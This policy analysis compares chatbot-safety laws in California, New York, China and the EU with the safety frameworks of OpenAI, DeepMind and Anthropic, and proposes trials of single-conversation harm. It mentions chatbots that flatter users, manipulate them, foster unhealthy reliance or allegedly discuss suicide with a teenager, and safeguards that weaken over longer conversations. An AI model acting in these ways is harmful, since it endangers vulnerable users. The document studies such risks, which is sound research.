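Lawmakers and developers who assume repeated exposure mostly do so indirectly, through a definition or a time limit. None of the main chatbot laws states that a single conversation is harmless. Repetition can determine which chatbots a law covers, what a company measures or when the company has to act, and many rules depend on it for only one of these.

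### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied to "companion chatbots" since January 2026. The law defines these as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, the law protects a new user from the first message.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include general chatbots that can recall earlier conversations and meet social needs when asked. A chatbot without memory would presumably be exempt, even if someone's first conversation with it lasted five hours.

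Once the law covers a chatbot, the company must refer a user to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, even in a single message. Only the reminder to take a break depends on long use. Companies must show it at least every three hours to users they know are minors, but most of the conversations in the chatbot trials lasted less than half an hour.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, named after Adam Raine. Its text (GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) keeps the earlier definition but limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The three-hour reminder appears to lapse in January 2027, six months before the new limits start.

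The limits reflect a concern about heavy use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a companion bill cited reports on the "addictive nature" of chatbots, and Senator Steve Padilla's office cited how often ChatGPT had allegedly mentioned suicide to Raine. A child could still have six ten-minute conversations before reaching the first limit.

Other parts of Adam's Law don't depend on repetition. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, flattering a child excessively or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health worry, any of which could happen in a single reply. If a child seems to be in imminent danger, the company must act at once. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the company will have to alert parents, but the law allows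 it to offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead.

From July 2027, companies must assess the risk of physical and severe psychological harm to children before they release a new chatbot. They choose the methods themselves, so one company might study a month of use and another might only score single replies. The law's standard for psychological harm is what would be foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company could read this as permission to ignore unusually vulnerable children, who may be most at risk from one bad conversation.

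New York's law relies more heavily on repeated use. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an "AI companion" simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general chatbot that only responds to what the user brings up may not qualify, in which case the law might not protect a suicidal person who uses it for only one evening.

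Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that New York's law took effect in November 2025 and that only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, whereas California lets injured users sue. New York requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026).

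According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed another chatbot bill because it considered California's definition too broad, and recommended New York's instead. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law, by contrast, requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, so its coverage doesn't depend on repeated use.

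### China

China's regulators narrowed their rules before finalising them. The December 2025 draft covered human-like AI that engages in "emotional interaction", which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted could mean only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that offer *continuing* emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists exemptions, including work assistants and services that answer factual questions, as long as they don't provide such interaction.

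The added word could exempt a service that people use only occasionally for emotional support. It is less clear how the rule would apply when someone asks a general assistant about a spreadsheet and, an hour later, about a divorce.

For covered services, several duties can arise from a single conversation. The measures, fully translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), ban both content that encourages suicide and psychological manipulation that leads users into harmful decisions. If a user becomes extremely upset, the service must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly appears about to attempt suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

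After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind people how long they have been using it. In the full text this duty applies to all users, though Latham & Watkins present it as a duty towards those who show signs of dependence. Companies must also assess safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how it handles emergencies, but it doesn't have to include a trial of how one conversation affects a user.

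### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, and the ban does not require repeated use. According to the law firm Wiggin, it covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. One conversation that tricks someone into stopping a vital medicine could meet that description. Significant harm can also build up over time, according to the Act's preamble.

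The ban is hard to apply for other reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a high threshold because several conditions must all be met, although a company need not have intended to manipulate anyone. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must also go beyond what the Commission's guidelines call "lawful persuasion". A chatbot that openly argues for a tax using true facts would probably be legal, even if it moved opinions by nine points. It is uncertain whether ordinary sycophancy counts as a manipulative technique.

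The European Commission's guidelines take almost the opposite approach to engagement from California's. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they list companion systems designed to be engaging among those unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as the systems don't manipulate or deceive.

Developers of the most advanced models can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that need particular attention and requires signatories to develop scenarios of how each risk could cause harm. The drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have such duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

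The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It highlights exchanges with many turns, but a single conversation can have many turns, so the code doesn't assume repeated exposure. However, because it focuses on strategic influence, a company could follow it closely without studying what happens when a lonely user asks for advice about a quarrel.

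### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Of developers' measures, OpenAI's work on emotional reliance comes closest to assuming repeated exposure. The company looks for patterns of use in which someone becomes attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being, and such patterns normally take time to develop. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, and it added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

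The tests score the model's replies rather than months of use. A grader checks whether a reply encourages an unhealthy attachment. OpenAI also scores replies to people who mention suicide, and reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of difficult cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company therefore doesn't assume that only repeated use is dangerous, but these scores don't measure how a reply affects a person.

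OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for, also originally graded models on persuasiveness. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o under that policy in 2024, voice conversations with the model shifted political opinions about two-thirds as much as conversations with people did, and almost none of the shift remained a week later.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. The framework now focuses on sudden or irreversible harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not base the change on a belief that harm requires repeated exposure, but the framework no longer calls for tests of how much one conversation can persuade someone.

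Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model", which could mean many conversations or several exchanges in one. The scale requirement limits the threshold more clearly, because a single death would not meet it, though many small harms together might.

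The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion because the company considered the ability too poorly understood. Under the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should not manipulate people or encourage reliance that isn't in a user's interest. The rule against manipulation applies to every reply, while the rule on reliance mainly concerns people who come back.

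Anthropic also tests replies about suicide and self-harm. In December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. A developer that checks only the first reply will miss some failures. This is a reason to test whole conversations, including a user's first conversation.

| Rule or measure | Does repetition limit which chatbots it covers? | Does it limit what companies measure? | Does it limit when they must act? |
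|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 law | Yes, through the ability to sustain a relationship | No | Only for break reminders |
| California, Adam's Law | Yes, same definition | No | Mainly for time limits |
| New York | Yes, most strictly | No measurement in the definition or notice rules | Only for later notices |
| China | Yes, through "continuing" interaction | Partly, because assessments cover time spent | Only for reminders about use and dependence |
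| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, emotional reliance | No | Yes, in what counts as reliance | No fixed number of conversations |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The assumption of repeated exposure is therefore most common in decisions about which chatbots to regulate. Lawmakers have mostly avoided it where the danger is most obvious, because a user who expresses suicidal intent needs a response whether they have had one conversation or many.

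### The case for assessing single conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week for whom a single conversation could matter.

The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect automatically. The same person may also appear in several weekly counts. OpenAI did not publish how many of these people were new to ChatGPT. The figure is not evidence that the chatbot made anyone suicidal, but it shows that very many people talk to a chatbot when one reply could affect whether they seek help.

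Suppose a bad reply would lead one in 10,000 of these people to harm themselves when they otherwise would not have. If all of them received such a reply, 120 more people would harm themselves each week. This rate is hypothetical, but a trial would be unlikely to reveal a risk that small. Researchers would have to expose about 30,000 people in crisis to the bad reply to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, and no ethics committee would allow that.

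A better answer could help just as many people if it persuaded one in 10,000 to call someone they trust. Neither effect would depend on attachment to the chatbot, and a reminder after two or three hours would usually come too late.

One-off decisions are another reason, besides crises, to assess single conversations. People resign from jobs, send money or change the dose of a medicine after asking a chatbot for advice.

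### Objections

The average effects are small, especially on mood, and most of them fade. Nobody has shown in a trial that a single chatbot conversation made someone do something dangerous. This is a good argument against treating every chat as a hazard or showing warnings to all users, and the one trial of warning labels found that they had little effect. It is a weaker argument against testing, because some people may react strongly even when the average effect is small.

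False alarms are a more practical problem. OpenAI estimated that 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 11,300 users per million, only 1,350 of them correctly, so roughly seven in eight flags would be false. Someone's earlier conversations could help separate real danger from a dark joke or a question for a novel, so waiting for more evidence has some value.

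How much these errors matter depends on what the company does next. Showing a helpline number to a novelist does little harm, but telephoning a parent can do a lot, for example if the child is afraid of that parent. To limit this risk, Adam's Law requires a credible and imminent threat before a company notifies a parent, and it rules out notification that would put the child in serious danger. Companies can also test a chatbot's effects before release without flagging any of its ordinary users.

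Trials of single conversations are relatively cheap, which matters because regulators and safety teams have limited time and money and might prefer to spend them on companion apps and very heavy users. In the AI Security Institute's advice trial, 2,302 people each talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes, about 770 hours in total. In the month-long companionship trial, 2,028 people were asked to have twenty conversations of five to ten minutes each, which would take between 3,400 and 6,800 hours in total. A developer could afford a short trial for each major model even if it could not afford a long one.

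The gravest known cases involved weeks or months of use, which is the most serious objection to covering short use. Those cases justify special rules for long use, such as checking whether safeguards still work after hundreds of messages. They don't justify exempting short use, partly because families and journalists are less likely to discover a harmful short conversation. If regulators had to choose, they could reasonably put long use first because of the lawsuits. They mostly don't have to, because the same crisis protocol can protect new and regular users.

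New York's definition is therefore harder to defend than California's time limits. The time limits protect heavy users without reducing protection for anyone else, but a definition based on sustained relationships can exempt a chatbot entirely, however harmful a single reply might be. Lawmakers could keep the narrow definition for rules about attachment and apply the rules about crises and dangerous advice to any chatbot open to the public.

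### How to test one conversation

To test whether a new model could harm people who bring it a personal problem, a company could recruit adults who have such a problem and aren't in crisis, and have a computer assign them to three groups. The first would discuss their problem with the model, the second would spend the same time writing about theirs, and the third would only answer questionnaires. Writing is a better active control than chatting about hobbies with the same model, because comparing the model with writing can reveal harms that all conversations with it share.

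The chatbot should behave as it will after release, with the same memory, tone and safeguards. The filter in the AI Security Institute's trial protected participants but made the results less informative about the product the public was using. One compromise is to have a second system block only the most dangerous replies, and to report every reply it blocks.

Researchers would measure distress and beliefs on the same day, after a week and after a month, and would measure some beliefs again after six months. They would also ask all three groups what they had done about the problem. With participants' consent, researchers could check appointment records or ask the other person in a quarrel whether they received an apology.

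Before the trial, they would also decide how large a drop in well-being counts as serious. Afterwards, in addition to the averages, they would compare the share of people in each group who got that much worse. This comparison is essential because some people get worse in any month, as 6 to 8% did in the advice trial.

A company shouldn't pass this test just because it found no significant difference, since a small enough trial will almost never find one. It should have to show that any increase in harm is below a limit set in advance. If 7% of people get worse without the chatbot, and the chatbot really does no harm, a trial needs about 2,600 people in each group to complete the follow-up to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of two percentage points.

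Researchers could test the repeated-exposure assumption directly by adding a fourth group whose members have, say, eight conversations over two months. They would question this group and the single-conversation group at the same intervals after each person's last conversation. The companionship trial did not match the timing this way.

Even a large trial of this kind would provide little evidence about people who are suicidal or psychotic, because researchers can't ethically include them. Companies can have actors or language models play a person in crisis and ask clinicians whether the chatbot's replies are acceptable, but this doesn't measure how the replies would affect a real person.

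A staggered release could provide some of the missing evidence. A company that expects a safeguard to help but can't introduce it everywhere at once could choose at random which users get it first, then compare the groups using data stripped of names. Nobody would receive a worse chatbot than the current one. The delay would have to be short, an independent ethics board should approve the plan, and the company should stop the comparison once the benefit was clear.

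Researchers can't ethically leave people believing a harmful conspiracy theory, which also limits what they can learn about how long false beliefs last. They could instead have a chatbot argue for something false but harmless, such as a made-up claim about the origin of a recipe, and correct it after a month. Participants would need to agree beforehand to receive some false information. This would be the first measurement of how long people believe a chatbot's false claim, though the result might not apply to beliefs about vaccines or a partner's loyalty.
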